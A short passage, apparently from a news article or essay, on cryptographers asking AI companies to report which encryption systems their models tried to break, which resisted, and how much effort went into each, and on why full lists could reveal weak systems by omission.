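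The cryptographers also want AI companies to report which systems they tried to break, which ones resisted and how much effort they put into each. Knowing which attacks failed would help a bank choose a replacement system, provided the companies tried hard enough. But a complete list of systems that resisted would reveal, by omission, which ones did not. While the weaknesses remain secret, the companies could limit their reports to the standards that governments want people to adopt.
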